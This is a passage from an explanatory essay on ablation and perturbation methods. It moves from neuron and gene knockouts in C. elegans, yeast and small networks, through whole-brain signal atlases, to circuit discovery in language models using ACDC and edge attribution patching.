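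Computing the values exactly requires the score for every combination of intact and missing parts. With n parts there are 2ⁿ combinations, so 8 parts need 256 experiments and the worm's 118 neuron classes would need about 3 × 10³⁵.

### Shapley values for worm chemotaxis

*Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* (Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues, 2005) applied the method to the taste experiments that Bargmann and Horvitz published in 1991. The data covered eight of the 16 pairs of sensory neurons that detect chemicals. For each pair, the laser had killed either both neurons or neither. Each worm crawled on a plate with an attractant on one side and a control spot on the other. Its score was the number of times it reached the attractant minus the number of times it reached the control spot.

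Bargmann and Horvitz had tested 31 of the 256 possible combinations. Kaufman and colleagues fitted a statistical model to those 31 and used it to predict the rest. To check the model, they left out one measured combination at a time and predicted its result from the others. These predictions accounted for 65% to 80% of the variation, depending on the attractant.

The ASE pair ranked first for all four attractants: serotonin, chlorine, biotin and cAMP (a small molecule that cells use for signaling), as Bargmann and Horvitz had already concluded. The analysis added a comparison of how widely the worm spreads each task over its neurons. Credit was divided more evenly for serotonin than for the other three. The pattern for chlorine was clearly different from those for biotin and cAMP, although Bargmann and Horvitz had thought the worm handled all three in much the same way.

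ASH's contribution was negative, meaning that worms would on average reach the attractant more successfully without it. This fits other experimental evidence that ASH detects harmful stimuli. ASE and ASH had a negative interaction for every attractant except chlorine. This could mean that the two pairs duplicate each other, by the rule above, or that they suppress each other. Kaufman and colleagues inferred mutual suppression because ASE drives the worm toward things and ASH drives it away, and they predicted that ASE would counteract avoidance.

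ASE's ranking is easy to trust because it agrees with the ablations, but the finer comparisons depend on 225 predicted scores, seven for every measured one. Averaging over so many predictions cancels random errors, as Kaufman and colleagues point out, but it does not remove a bias in one direction. The other eight pairs were intact throughout, so any backup they provided went undetected, as did any backup from neurons outside the pharynx in 1989.

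### How much single removals miss

In *Can single knockouts accurately single out gene functions?*, Deutscher, Meilijson and colleagues (2008) measured how much single deletions miss. They used a computer model of yeast metabolism with 619 genes, which let them run as many experiments as they liked. For growth as a whole, deleting one gene at a time missed about a third of the genes that contributed. The missed genes mattered little, however, since those found by single deletions accounted for up to 96% of the total credit.

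The results were different when they examined the production of individual substances, such as a particular amino acid. For some of these tasks, single deletions revealed only 20% of the contributing genes, and those genes held just 40% of the credit. Deutscher and colleagues suggest that growth looks simpler because it requires all the substances at once, like an AND gate, so any gene that is indispensable for even one substance is indispensable for growth. A broad measure of behavior can thus make a system look more localized than measures of the narrower tasks within it would.

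The obvious remedy is to test larger groups of genes. In the model, the number of groups whose removal was fatal rose with group size, to roughly 200,000 groups of four, but they made up an ever smaller fraction of the combinations to test. Even a fast computer can't get far by testing every combination, and it isn't clear what anyone would do with a list of 200,000 interactions.

### Every pair and triple in the wiring model

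In the worm, it is still feasible to test the deletion of every pair and triple of neurons on a computer. Towlson and Barabási did this, repeating Yan and colleagues' count of independently controllable muscles after each deletion. Of the 279 neurons, 20 lower the count when deleted alone. In the table, a set is jointly essential if deleting it lowers the count but deleting any smaller part of it does not.

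| | Tested | Lower the count | Jointly essential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 38,781 | 5,428 | 57 |
| Triples | 3,580,779 | 732,952 | 46 |

Nearly all the combinations that cause harm do so because they contain something already known to matter. Among pairs in which neither neuron is essential alone, only about one in 590 is jointly essential. For comparison, Deutscher and colleagues cite an experiment on living yeast in which about one in 150 gene pairs was fatal.

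Simple counting mostly explains these results. Four muscles just below the worm's neck receive input from only six neurons. After any three of these die, at most three independent signals can reach the four muscles, so the worm loses independent control of one of them. There are 20 ways to choose three neurons from six, which accounts for 20 of the 46 triples. The pairs involve just 16 neurons, most of them motor neurons in the ventral cord, and affect a small group of muscles toward the tail.

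These predictions come from a wiring diagram, and Towlson and Barabási did not test them in animals. The calculation covers only muscle control, and a worm that can no longer move one muscle independently might look quite normal. In 30 of the 57 pairs, at least one neuron lies in a region where the wiring data are partial or missing.

In the supplement to *Synthetic ablations in the C. elegans nervous system*, Towlson and Barabási check their results against better wiring data, using the 2019 map without its weakest connections. Removing 53 of the 57 pairs and 17 of the 46 triples still reduced control, which they call encouraging. But on that map twelve more neurons are essential on their own, and each of those 53 pairs and 17 triples contains at least one of the twelve, so none of the original combinations is still *jointly* essential. The newer map supports the view that these neurons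 matter for movement, but not the claim that they compensate for one another's loss.

The model also rules out from the start any case where deleting a second neuron restores control that the worm lost with the first. In real nervous systems, however, a behavior disrupted by damage to one brain region sometimes returns partly or fully after damage to another, which neuroscientists call the Sprague effect.

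### A small network that plays Space Invaders

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, found the same effect in a system small enough to explain. They evolved a network to play the arcade game Space Invaders. It has 12 inputs, which summarize two successive frames of the game, and six outputs, one for each action the player can take. The network averaged 337 points, far below the 1,652 of a typical person but more than twice the 148 of random moves, so it had clearly learned something.

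They first disabled every node and every connection, one at a time. Silencing output node 0 did almost nothing, but cutting the loop from node 0 back to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection. This is odd because silencing the node removes all 11 of its connections, including the loop. They then estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders of removal. Node 0 now ranked first among the nodes, and its loop ranked first among the connections. A connection into node 0 from input node −4 had a strongly negative value, although cutting it alone had made no particular difference.

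Node 0 turned out to be the action "do nothing." The input from node −4 excites it, and the loop holds it down.

| Loop on node 0 | Input from node −4 | Play |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | Normal |
| Cut | Intact | Freezes |
| Intact | Cut | Normal |
| Cut | Cut | Normal |

Without the loop, node 0 becomes overactive and the player stops acting. Cutting the input as well removes the excitation, and play recovers. If normal play scores 1 and freezing scores 0, cutting the loop alone lowers the score from 1 to 0, while cutting the input alone leaves it at 1. The Shapley values for this simplified pair are ½ for the loop and −½ for the input, with an interaction of +1. Fakhar and Hilgetag's estimates for the full network have the same signs, and these two connections had the strongest positive interaction of any pair.

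Fakhar and Hilgetag also recorded how much each single cut changed the pattern of activity across the network. The cuts that changed activity most tended to hurt performance most. Neither measurement was closely related to the Shapley ranking, so their agreement would have given false confidence to anyone relying on single cuts.

The single cuts correctly showed that the working network can do without node 0. Fakhar and Hilgetag call these results biased, which is fair if the goal is to divide up credit. But in a random order, a part joins when on average half the others are missing, so its Shapley value largely reflects how it would behave in badly damaged networks that never play the game. The mechanism in the table also explains the two connections' ranking better than the node's, because a silenced node needs no loop to suppress it. Fakhar and Hilgetag say that the Shapley value does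 not reveal mechanisms. They found this one by using the ranking to decide where to look and then watching the nodes' activity. The estimates for pairs were rougher because they came from 100 orders instead of 1,000.

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, have since applied the method to a large language model, Mixtral 8x7B, though at a coarse scale. Each of the model's 32 layers has eight alternative processing blocks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. They scored all 256 experts on arithmetic and then tested the model on grade-school word problems, where it normally gets about 65% right. Removing the 70 lowest-scoring experts lowered accuracy by 14%, and removing a single high-scoring expert lowered it by a similar amount. Removing the top 40 reduced accuracy to zero. Dixit and colleagues take the small effect of removing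 the 70 as a possible sign of redundancy. It could also mean that many of those experts mainly serve other tasks, which a test on word problems alone would not show.

### Compensation while the worm grows

An animal can adjust after losing neurons, and the worms in the touch experiments had time to do so because they grew up without the neurons being tested. The discussion so far has treated the rest of the system as fixed after a part is removed.

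*Chronic vs acute manipulations reveal degeneracy in a thermosensory neuron network* (Yeon, Takeishi and Sengupta, 2021) shows how much the delay can matter. A well-fed worm that is too warm crawls toward cooler ground, but after two or three hours without food it loses this preference. The same laboratory had earlier silenced the sensory neuron AWC only during the test, and starved worms still crawled toward cooler ground as fed worms do, so AWC looked necessary for the effect of hunger. Yeon and colleagues then silenced AWC throughout the worm's growth after hatching, and hunger had its normal effect. Killing AWC genetically gave the same result.

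The neuron ASI had taken over AWC's role. Silencing ASI alone, briefly or long-term, made no difference, but silencing both neurons throughout growth abolished the effect of hunger. Long-term ablation alone would have made AWC look dispensable, and brief silencing alone would not have shown that ASI could take its place.

Yeon and colleagues suspect that a signaling molecule from AWC normally prevents ASI from taking on this role. Worms with a mutation in *ins-32*, a gene for an insulin-like peptide, responded normally to hunger unless ASI was also silent. The same was true of worms that had grown up without a working AWC. It is still unclear how ASI compensates, but the researchers think a change in chemical signaling is more likely than new synapses. A wiring map would not show such a change.

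Long-term silencing can also reveal an effect that brief silencing does not. Silencing the interneuron AIZ during the test had no effect on cold-seeking, but silencing it throughout growth weakened cold-seeking in both fed and starved worms. Chung and colleagues found that worms without AIZ do not seek the cold at all. That loss may partly reflect the effects of living without AIZ for days, not only what AIZ does from moment to moment.

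An ablation in a language model is closer to the brief silencing, because the weights stay fixed and the model cannot develop around the missing part. However, its later layers can sometimes make up for the loss within the same forward pass.

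## Recording and stimulating the whole worm brain

An ablation shows what a worm can no longer do, but not what signals the missing neuron sent, when it sent them, or which cells received them. To learn that, researchers have to observe living neurons. Calcium flows into a neuron when it is active, so they engineer worms whose neurons contain a protein that glows more brightly when this happens, and film the worm's head through a microscope.

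Telling the glowing cells apart was the hard part. In 2021 a team led by Eviatar Yemini introduced a strain whose neurons also carry colored markers, so that color and position together identify each cell. Researchers could then compare the activity of identified neurons with the wiring map. According to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*, they found no correlation, and an independent team got the same result a year later. Some neuroscientists could not believe it, while others found it no stranger than the difference between hardware and software.

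Those recordings captured only spontaneous activity. When two neurons become active together, one may be driving the other, or a third may be driving both. If a neuron stays quiet, an experimenter can't learn anything about its connections from the recording. An experimenter can avoid both problems by activating one neuron and watching the rest.

### An atlas of signals

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, did this for most of the worm's head. Their worms had a light-sensitive protein in every neuron. Every 30 seconds, they aimed a laser at one neuron while recording the others. Each pulse lasted a third or half of a second, just long enough to produce a response about as large as an odor would. The worms were awake but held still, and each session lasted up to 40 minutes.

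In 113 worms, the team measured 23,433 ordered pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. They called a pair functionally connected if stimulating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second, by any route. Only 1,310 pairs, or 6%, met this standard. Some of the others passed an equally strict test for having no response, but for many the data were too few or too variable to tell whether the second neuron responded.

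The wiring map predicted some of this. The more synaptic steps separated two neurons, the less likely they were to be functionally connected. But functionally connected pairs were on average 2.1 steps apart, so signals often either pass through intermediate neurons or travel without synapses. A large fraction of the pairs that share a synapse also passed the test for having no response.

Since a signal can take many routes at once, comparing it with the synapses between two neurons is not quite fair to the map. Randi and colleagues therefore simulated the whole network. They took the strengths of connections from synapse counts and their signs (excitatory or inhibitory) from the genes each neuron expresses. They stimulated each simulated neuron and compared the simulated responses with the real ones, allowing one scaling factor to convert between the two. The measure of agreement was

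R² = 1 − Σ(measured − predicted)² / Σ(measured − average)²

A perfect prediction gives an R² of 1, and predicting the average response for every pair gives 0. The simulation scored below 0, so it did worse than guessing the average.

A model with a negative R² can still identify which pairs respond most strongly. Suppose three pairs respond with strengths 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and a model predicts no response from the first two and exactly 0.4 from the third. It correctly identifies the strongest response, but its R² is −5.5 because it missed the other two. The worm results were similar. Pairs that the simulation predicted would respond strongly did tend to respond more strongly than the rest, but the team also measured large responses where the simulation predicted almost none.

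One likely cause is that synapse counts and gene expression are poor guides to what a connection does. For example, the temperature-sensing neuron AFD can inhibit its main partner, AIY, through the transmitter glutamate, but in practice it excites AIY because it also releases a neuropeptide, a small protein-like molecule that neurons use as a signal. When Randi and colleagues instead fitted the strengths and signs of connections to the measurements, still allowing only connections in the map, agreement improved but remained poor.

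The measurements have limits too. The engineered worms crawl at 0.02 to 0.03 millimeters per second, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms, so their nervous systems may not work quite normally. Stimulating neurons one at a time also misses effects that require several neurons to be active together, just as single ablations miss parts that can replace each other. If a neuron responds only when two others are active together, it won't respond when either one is stimulated alone.

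### Signals without synapses

Some of the unexpected responses came from chemicals that do not cross a synapse. Neurons package neuropeptides and transmitters such as serotonin and dopamine in dense-core vesicles. Once released, these chemicals can drift through the surrounding fluid and act on any cell with the right receptor. An electron microscope can show the vesicles but not where their contents go.

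To test how much these signals matter, Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 worms that lacked the gene *unc-31*. Its protein helps dense-core vesicles fuse with the cell's outer membrane, so without it the vesicles largely fail to release their contents. Ordinary synapses and gap junctions should still work. Removing the gene in effect ablates one kind of signal while leaving every cell in place.

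Many functional connections survived in the mutants, as expected for connections that run through synapses. But the mutants had a smaller proportion of functional connections than normal worms, and signals in the mutants agreed somewhat better with the wiring map.

The neuron RID shows the effect most clearly. It has few outgoing synapses, and they are weak. In normal worms, stimulating RID activated the sensory neurons URX, ADL and AWB, although the simulation predicted no response. In the mutants, these responses shrank or disappeared. All three neurons have receptors for peptides that RID makes. The shortest wired routes from RID to these cells take two or three steps, and each relies on a single synaptic contact that appears in only one of four wiring maps.

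The researchers chose RID because biologists already suspected it of signaling this way, so this case shows that such signals exist but not how common they are. To look for others without choosing candidates in advance, they searched for pairs that were functionally connected in normal worms and passed the strict test for *no* response in the mutants. The strict test matters because there were only a sixth as many mutants as normal worms, so a connection could easily go undetected in the mutants by chance. Fifty-three pairs qualified, which is few compared with 1,310, but the search would miss any pair that communicates both through synapses and outside them. The mutants had also lacked the gene all their lives, so their nervous systems may have adjusted, as happened in worms raised without a working AWC neuron.

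These signals were surprisingly fast. Biologists had mostly thought that neuropeptides act slowly, making a neuron more or less excitable over minutes or hours. In the 53 pairs, the responses were about as fast as those in functionally connected pairs generally, and some took less than a second. Randi and colleagues suggest that the worm's small size may help, since the peptides do not have far to drift. Peptide signals might be slower or weaker in a larger brain.

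Also in 2023, biologists published a map of the worm's possible neuropeptide signals, sometimes called its wireless connectome. They used gene expression to match neurons that make a peptide with neurons that have a receptor for it. The Transmitter reports that neurons have more of these peptide links than synaptic ones on average. Like the synaptic map, the peptide map shows which signals are possible, not which ones a worm uses at a given moment. But at least one prediction based on it has held up. The map indicates that the command neuron AVD, one of its 25 most connected neurons, responds to its own peptides. If so, the left and right AVD cells should also be able to signal to each other. Stimulating the right cell strongly activated the left one in normal worms but not in the mutants, even though the two cells share no synapse in three of four wiring maps and only a very weak gap junction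 in the fourth.

### One wiring diagram, several behaviors

Neuromodulators are chemicals that change how neurons and synapses work, often at a distance. They let the same wiring produce different behavior.

For example, the sensory neuron ADL drives the worm away from a pheromone through its chemical synapses and draws it toward other worms through its gap junctions. Those gap junctions connect ADL to RMG, a hub neuron that several other sensory neurons also connect to through gap junctions, and together these neurons promote gathering. A neuropeptide receptor called NPR-1 can effectively silence RMG. The sensory neurons' chemical synapses continue to work, so ADL can still drive the worm away from the pheromone. The worm can therefore switch between the two behaviors without gaining or losing any synapses.

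This makes ablation results harder to interpret. If NPR-1 has already silenced the RMG hub, the worm is not gathering, so killing RMG will have no effect on gathering. The experimenter might conclude that RMG plays no role in the behavior. Whether a neuron is necessary can depend on the worm's chemical state during the test.

Biologists worked out the same principle in more detail in the crab *Cancer borealis*. The stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 27 neurons, controls two rhythms of the crab's stomach. Neuromodulators affect every neuron and every synapse in the cluster. Some synapses visible in the anatomy have no effect until a neuromodulator strengthens them, and some neurons switch from one rhythm to the other. The cluster has no fixed boundary between two circuits, though biologists speak of two for convenience.

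Recording a neuron as it switches rhythms does not necessarily reveal what caused the switch. In one simulation, a central neuron was linked to a pair of neurons that fired quickly and a pair that fired slowly. Modelers could switch the central neuron from one rhythm to the other by changing the electrical synapses, the chemical synapses onto it, or the inhibition within each pair. These three different mechanisms produced similar activity.

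### How tyramine coordinates a turn

A neuromodulator can also organize a behavior from one second to the next. In *Neural sequences underlying directed turning in Caenorhabditis elegans*, Kramer, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied how worms steer by smell. Gray's account of navigation covered how often worms turn, and biologists had generally assumed that the direction of each turn was random. Kramer and colleagues filmed worms crawling toward butanone, which attracts them, or away from octanol, which repels them at the concentrations used. For comparison, they combined each worm's heading before a turn with the angle of another turn picked at random from the same video. The real turns improved the worm's heading more often than these shuffled ones. Worms further off course also made larger turns. The worms turned to the correct side only slightly more often than chance, but the effect was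 statistically clear.

The team then recorded from 32 worms as they crawled freely and ran into octanol, identifying about 102 neurons per worm. Each change of direction came with a sequence of activity in neurons that control the head. The team also silenced or killed these neurons to see which ones the worm needed in order to turn toward butanone.

| Class | Activity in the intact worm | Choice of side without it |
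|---|---|---|
| SMB | Follows head swings and responds to odor while crawling forward | No clear change |
| SAA | Responds to odor, then grows during the reversal and anticipates the side of the turn | Worse |
| SMD | Active in the turn, reflecting its side and size | Worse |
| RIV | Active in the turn, reflecting its side and size | No clear change |

The two columns do not match, which shows that a neuron can carry information about a choice without being needed to make it. SMB responds to the odor, but the worm can choose a side without SMB, perhaps because other neurons carry the same information. RIV's activity reflects which way the worm turns, but silencing RIV changes the size of the turn, not whether the worm picks the correct side.

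Two other classes, AUA and RME, fit the OR pattern. Activating either made worms reverse more often, but silencing either had no clear effect on the reversal rate. Kramer and colleagues call them sufficient but not necessary for starting a reversal, so an ablation study would probably have missed both.

To find out what coordinates the sequence, the team tested more than 50 mutants for problems with finding or avoiding odors. One mutant that did badly lacked *tdc-1*, a gene the worm needs to make the neuromodulator tyramine. The worm also uses tyramine to make a second modulator, octopamine, so the lack of either one could have been responsible. Worms that could make tyramine but not octopamine steered about as well as normal worms. Restoring the gene only in the neuron RIM, which releases tyramine, repaired the mutants' steering, while restoring it only in the neuron that makes octopamine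 did not.

The mutants could still curve gradually toward an odor as they crawled forward, but they were worse at timing their reversals and at matching the size of a turn to the size of their error. They also make shorter reversals and shallower turns in general, but this probably doesn't explain their poor steering, because worms with the neuron AIB silenced also have abnormal reversals and still directed their turns correctly.

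Recordings from 17 of the mutants showed that tyramine affects several classes of neurons. Some, including AUA and RME, normally change their activity as the worm switches between forward and backward movement, but in the mutants those changes almost vanished. SAA's activity was also abnormal, and the neurons that promote reversals were more active than usual. The best-known neurons for forward movement, such as AVB, behaved much as usual, so the sequence did not collapse completely.

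Silencing RIM impaired the response to most of the odors tested, but RIM did not react when a worm met octanol and only became active once the worm began to reverse. It seems to supply tyramine, a chemical that other neurons need for directed turning, though ablation alone might have suggested that RIM controlled the turning. It is less clear where tyramine acts. The worm has five known tyramine receptors, and removing any one of them left odor-finding intact. Removing all five impaired the response to some odors but not others, and less severely than removing tyramine. There may be a sixth receptor, although the team could not rule out an effect of octopamine. Most neurons with tyramine receptors showed no significant change in the mutants, so a map of the receptors would not have identified the neurons that depend on tyramine here.

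### Many neurons for one behavior

*Synchronization properties in C. elegans* summarizes earlier whole-brain recordings in which a large fraction of the nervous system, not just a few motor circuits, took part in coordinated activity that followed the worm's movements. This activity was low-dimensional, meaning that a few numbers can describe most of what many neurons are doing because the neurons rise and fall together in a small number of patterns. Atanas, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans*, modeled how each neuron's activity relates to behavior and assigned the results to cells on the wiring map. For some neurons, the relationship changed with the worm's state, so a label such as "reversal neuron" may be accurate only some of the time.

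Whole-network recordings have also complicated the division of labor that Bargmann and others found among the worm's sensory neurons, in which AWA and AWC detect attractive odors and AWB and ASH detect unpleasant stimuli. Octanol, a standard repellent, should activate only AWB and ASH, but a strong octanol solution produced responses in at least ten classes of sensory neuron, including AWA, ASE and AWC. AWC responded as it does to an attractive odor, becoming less active when the octanol arrived and more active when it left.

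Octanol repelled the worms at 2.2 millimolar but attracted them at less than a third of that concentration. ASH responded more weakly at lower concentrations, while AWC's response hardly changed. The researchers concluded that ASH drives the worm away from octanol, AWC drives it toward octanol, and the balance between them determines which way it moves. They tested this with worms that had a mutation that stops AWC from sensing odors but leaves ASH working. Octanol repelled these worms at every concentration tested. The mutation also disables several other sensory neurons, so the experiment is stronger evidence for two opposing signals than for AWC being the only source of attraction.

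Normal worms avoided strong octanol overall because they crawled faster while they were in it, not because they turned back at its edge. Worms that reached the edge crossed into the octanol about twice as often as they reversed, and those leaving it often turned around and stayed. In a simple simulation, a 60% increase in speed was enough to turn attraction into avoidance.

Kramer and colleagues, who also used octanol, saw ASH respond but found no change in AWC. They used less octanol and tested moving worms on agar, while the other team tested immobilized worms in liquid. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement. It's too soon to say that every odor involves a large part of the worm's sensory system in ordinary life.

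The ablation results still hold. ASH drives avoidance, and AWC drives attraction. But each neuron now looks like one of several influences on how the worm responds to a given odor, and the neurons' combined activity may represent the odor itself.

A small set of neurons might be sufficient to produce a behavior even when activity is widespread. When a worm reverses, many neurons may change because they receive signals about the reversal, not because they help cause it, and recording alone can't distinguish the two. How widely activity spreads may also depend on the behavior. In a simulation from *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, neurons for forward and backward movement mostly fell into separate groups, each made up of neurons that responded alike, while neurons for sensing chemicals and touch were scattered over several groups. That result comes from a model driven by artificial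 stimulation, but it agrees with ablation experiments, in which movement circuits were easier to isolate than the interneurons behind chemotaxis.

### Comparing the wiring map with the signal map

Even if individual synapses predict signals poorly, the two maps might still share a broader organization. Dvali, Seguin and colleagues tested this with the atlas data in *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network* (2024; published in *PRX Life* in 2025). The team included Andrew Leifer, whose Princeton laboratory had made the atlas. They used a statistical method to sort the same 188 head neurons in each map into communities, or groups with similar patterns of connection.

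| | Wiring map | Signal map |
|---|---|---|
| Share of possible one-way links present | 9.2% | 3.3% |
| Number of communities | 20 | 6 |
| Tendency of left and right partners to share a community | 38-fold | 2-fold |
| Most connected neurons | Mainly interneurons | Sensory, motor and interneurons about equally |

The communities in the two maps hardly matched, scoring 0.105 on a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Forcing the method to find the same number of communities in both maps lowered the score further. Each map also has a set of highly connected neurons, or hubs, with many links to one another, but the two sets share only the AVE pair.

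The clear exception was the pharynx, whose neurons formed a community of their own in both maps. Only two synaptic connections join it to the rest of the nervous system. Dvali and colleagues suggest that only such extreme features of the wiring may appear in the signal map. But even the pharynx was less isolated in the signal map than in the wiring map, and appeared to send signals widely to other neurons.

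The largest signal community contained most of the amphid sensory neurons and nearly all the command neurons for movement. For example, ASH and AVA share a community in the signal map but not in the wiring map. This grouping makes sense because the worm has to back away from harmful chemicals. A community in the signal map may therefore be closer to what researchers mean by a behavioral circuit, since it can include a whole route from sensation to movement.

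Uneven data could have distorted the comparison, because neurons that the team observed more often also tended to have more functional connections, with a correlation of 0.71. Dvali and colleagues found that uneven observation could not fully explain which neurons were hubs. The main differences also remained when they repeated the analysis with stricter and looser criteria for counting a link.

### Fitting the wiring to the activity

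A mismatch between the two maps does not show that signals ignore the wiring. Consider a simple network in which

dx/dt = −x + Wx + u

Here x is the activity of each neuron, W holds the strengths of the direct connections, and u is the outside stimulation. The term −x makes activity fade when nothing sustains it. If the network settles down under steady stimulation, the activity it reaches is

x = u + Wu + W²u + W³u + …

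The second term is the effect of one-step routes, the third is the effect of two-step routes, and so on. Electron microscopy shows which entries of W can be nonzero, while a stimulation experiment measures something like the whole sum.

Suppose neuron A excites B with strength 1 and C with strength 0.5, and B inhibits C with strength 0.5. Stimulating A has a direct effect of 0.5 on C and an indirect effect of 1 × (−0.5), which cancel, so C does not respond despite its synapse from A. Removing that synapse leaves only the indirect effect, so C responds with −0.5 although A no longer connects to it directly. Both kinds of mismatch in the atlas can therefore arise in a network that signals only through synapses.

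*Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, a preprint posted in November 2024, uses a noisy linear model of this kind. Matthew Creamer, a researcher in Leifer's group, and his colleagues restricted the model to connections on the wiring map and fitted the strengths of those connections to part of the atlas data. They then tested whether it could predict the responses they had held back. The Transmitter reports that the model captured responses both between neurons that share a synapse and between neurons that do not. The model did poorly when the team scrambled the wiring or removed the restriction.

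The scrambled map is the important control because any model with enough adjustable strengths might fit the data it was trained on. Here, the true pattern of connections helped to predict new data. Another model, which simulates the voltage of every neuron, also predicted the activity of withheld neurons significantly better with the wiring map than without it. Leifer concludes that "most signaling is happening along the wires."

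It's less clear why this succeeded when the 2023 attempt by Randi and colleagues to fit connection strengths did badly. They relied on simplifying assumptions about how the network behaves, so the form of the model probably matters as well as the fitting. Both studies also use the same atlas and come from the same laboratory.

Good predictions also don't prove that the model has found the routes signals actually take. Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist who was not involved, told The Transmitter that only the model knows where the causality comes from. He suggested testing it on a better-understood part of the nervous system, such as the sensory pathways. Because the wiring is so dense, the model could attribute a chemical signal to a chain of synapses that doesn't carry it. The failure with scrambled wiring shows that the model's freedom to do this is limited, but it doesn't rule out such errors.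 Creamer accepts that signals outside synapses may be very important for particular connections, even if they account for a minority overall.

The wiring limits which routes a synaptic signal can take, and knowing those limits improves predictions of activity across the head. But the wiring does not determine the strength or sign of a connection, or which routes are in use at a given moment, and it does not include signaling by peptides. To predict activity from the wiring map, researchers had to supply the missing quantities by recording from living worms.

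Those quantities may not stay constant. *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* notes that a worm can learn within a minute-long trial, so a map averaged over trials cannot explain how behavior changes from minute to minute. The atlas also averages over 113 worms, but the same stimulation often produced different responses in different worms or in the same worm at different times. Leifer's group hopes to put worms into a known state, such as hunger or arousal, and see how the pattern of signals changes.

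## How edge ablation finds a circuit in a language model

Worm biologists had to record from living animals to learn how strong each connection was and whether it excited or inhibited. Researchers who study a language model know every weight from the start, and they can read every signal and cut any single edge. But they don't have time to try every cut, because even GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges between its attention heads and MLP layers.

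The search usually runs in this order:

1. Choose a behavior that the model shows reliably.
2. Write prompts that call for the behavior, and pair each with a contrasting prompt.
3. Choose a number that measures the behavior.
4. Score every edge by how much that number changes when the edge carries its contrasting value.
5. Keep some of the edges as the proposed circuit.
6. Ablate everything outside the circuit, then ablate only the circuit, and see how much of the behavior remains each time.

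### Which name comes next

The indirect-object task is the field's standard example. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", a model should continue with "Mary". In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) make the contrasting prompt by changing the second "John" to a third name, such as "Sally", which makes "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. Both prompts have the same grammar and need a name next, so the experiment identifies the parts of the model that track which name has appeared twice.

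*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) points out that if researchers instead replaced a name with a random one, they would be studying how the model prefers the right name to an unrelated one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reviews how the choice of prompts and the type of ablation can also change which circuit researchers find.

Researchers usually measure the behavior by the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A logit is the raw score a model gives each possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. GPT-2 small averages a difference of about 4.1 on one set of these prompts, which corresponds to odds of roughly 60 to 1 for the right name. The difference should be near zero on the contrasting prompts.

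Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out GPT-2 small's circuit for this task by hand and published it in 2023. They used path patching, which restricts an intervention to one path through the model (*Unboxing the Black Box*, 2025). Their circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they grouped by function. "Name mover" heads copy a name from the sentence into the answer, and "S-inhibition" heads steer them away from the repeated name. "Negative name movers" make the right answer less likely, for reasons that are not obvious, and "backup name movers" take over when researchers ablate the main ones.

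*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* translates this circuit into 1,041 edges, about 3% of the total. With only those edges intact, the logit difference was 3.24, compared with 4.11 for the whole model. That is a good result, but it took experts a lot of work to find the circuit for one narrow behavior in one small model.

### Cutting edges one at a time

The algorithm ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) automates edge removal. It starts with the complete graph and works backward from the output. At each component, it tests the incoming edges one at a time, replacing the value each edge carries with its value on the contrasting prompt and running the model again. If the predictions hardly change, ACDC removes the edge permanently; otherwise, it restores the edge.

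To measure the change, ACDC compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) × log[P(t)/Q(t)]

Here P(t) is the intact model's probability for token t, and Q(t) is the probability after the cuts. The sum is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. Writing G for the full graph and H for what is left of it so far, ACDC removes an edge when

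D(G‖H without the edge) − D(G‖H) < τ

where τ is a threshold that the researcher sets. Suppose τ is 0.05 and the cuts so far have brought the divergence to 0.10. A cut that raises it to 0.12 stays. If the next cut would raise it from 0.12 to 0.30, that edge goes back in.

The threshold τ limits only the damage from each cut, so small amounts of damage can add up over many cuts. In a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions (the "docstring" task), raising τ from 0.005 to 0.095 shrank the circuit from 258 edges to 34 and raised the final divergence from 0.33 to 1.2.

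Because each cut builds on the earlier ones, ACDC handles redundancy better than separate cuts do, though not well. Separate cuts miss both inputs to an OR gate. ACDC removes whichever input it tests first, since the output doesn't change, and keeps the other, since removing both would change the output. It therefore recovers only half the mechanism, and the search order determines which half.

On the indirect-object task with τ at 0.0575, ACDC kept nine heads, all of them among Wang's 26 heads. The run took eight minutes on one high-end GPU. On a graph that also split each head into its query, key and value inputs, runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours. The nine heads were enough to do the task, but they included no negative name movers. At a much lower threshold, ACDC kept 443 edges and did find negative heads, along with several heads that nobody had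 documented.

### Estimating every cut from one gradient

A gradient measures how fast the score changes as some quantity inside the model moves slightly. If the score kept changing at the same rate all the way, one could predict the effect of a cut without making it, by multiplying the size of the change by the gradient. Neel Nanda proposed this shortcut under the name attribution patching. For an edge from component u to component v, the estimate is

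EAP score = (z′ − z) · ∂M/∂v

where M is the measure of the behavior, z is u's output on the original prompt, z′ is its output on the contrasting prompt, and ∂M/∂v is the gradient of M with respect to v's input on the original prompt. The outputs and gradients are vectors, so the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A negative score predicts that cutting the edge will weaken the behavior.

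The saving comes from the backward pass, the calculation developers use to train models. One backward pass gives the gradient at the input of every component. A researcher runs the model forward on the contrasting prompt, then forward and backward on the original, and can then score all 32,000 edges by multiplication. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) turned this into a search method called edge attribution patching (EAP), which ranks the edges by the absolute value of their scores and keeps as many from the top as the researcher wants.

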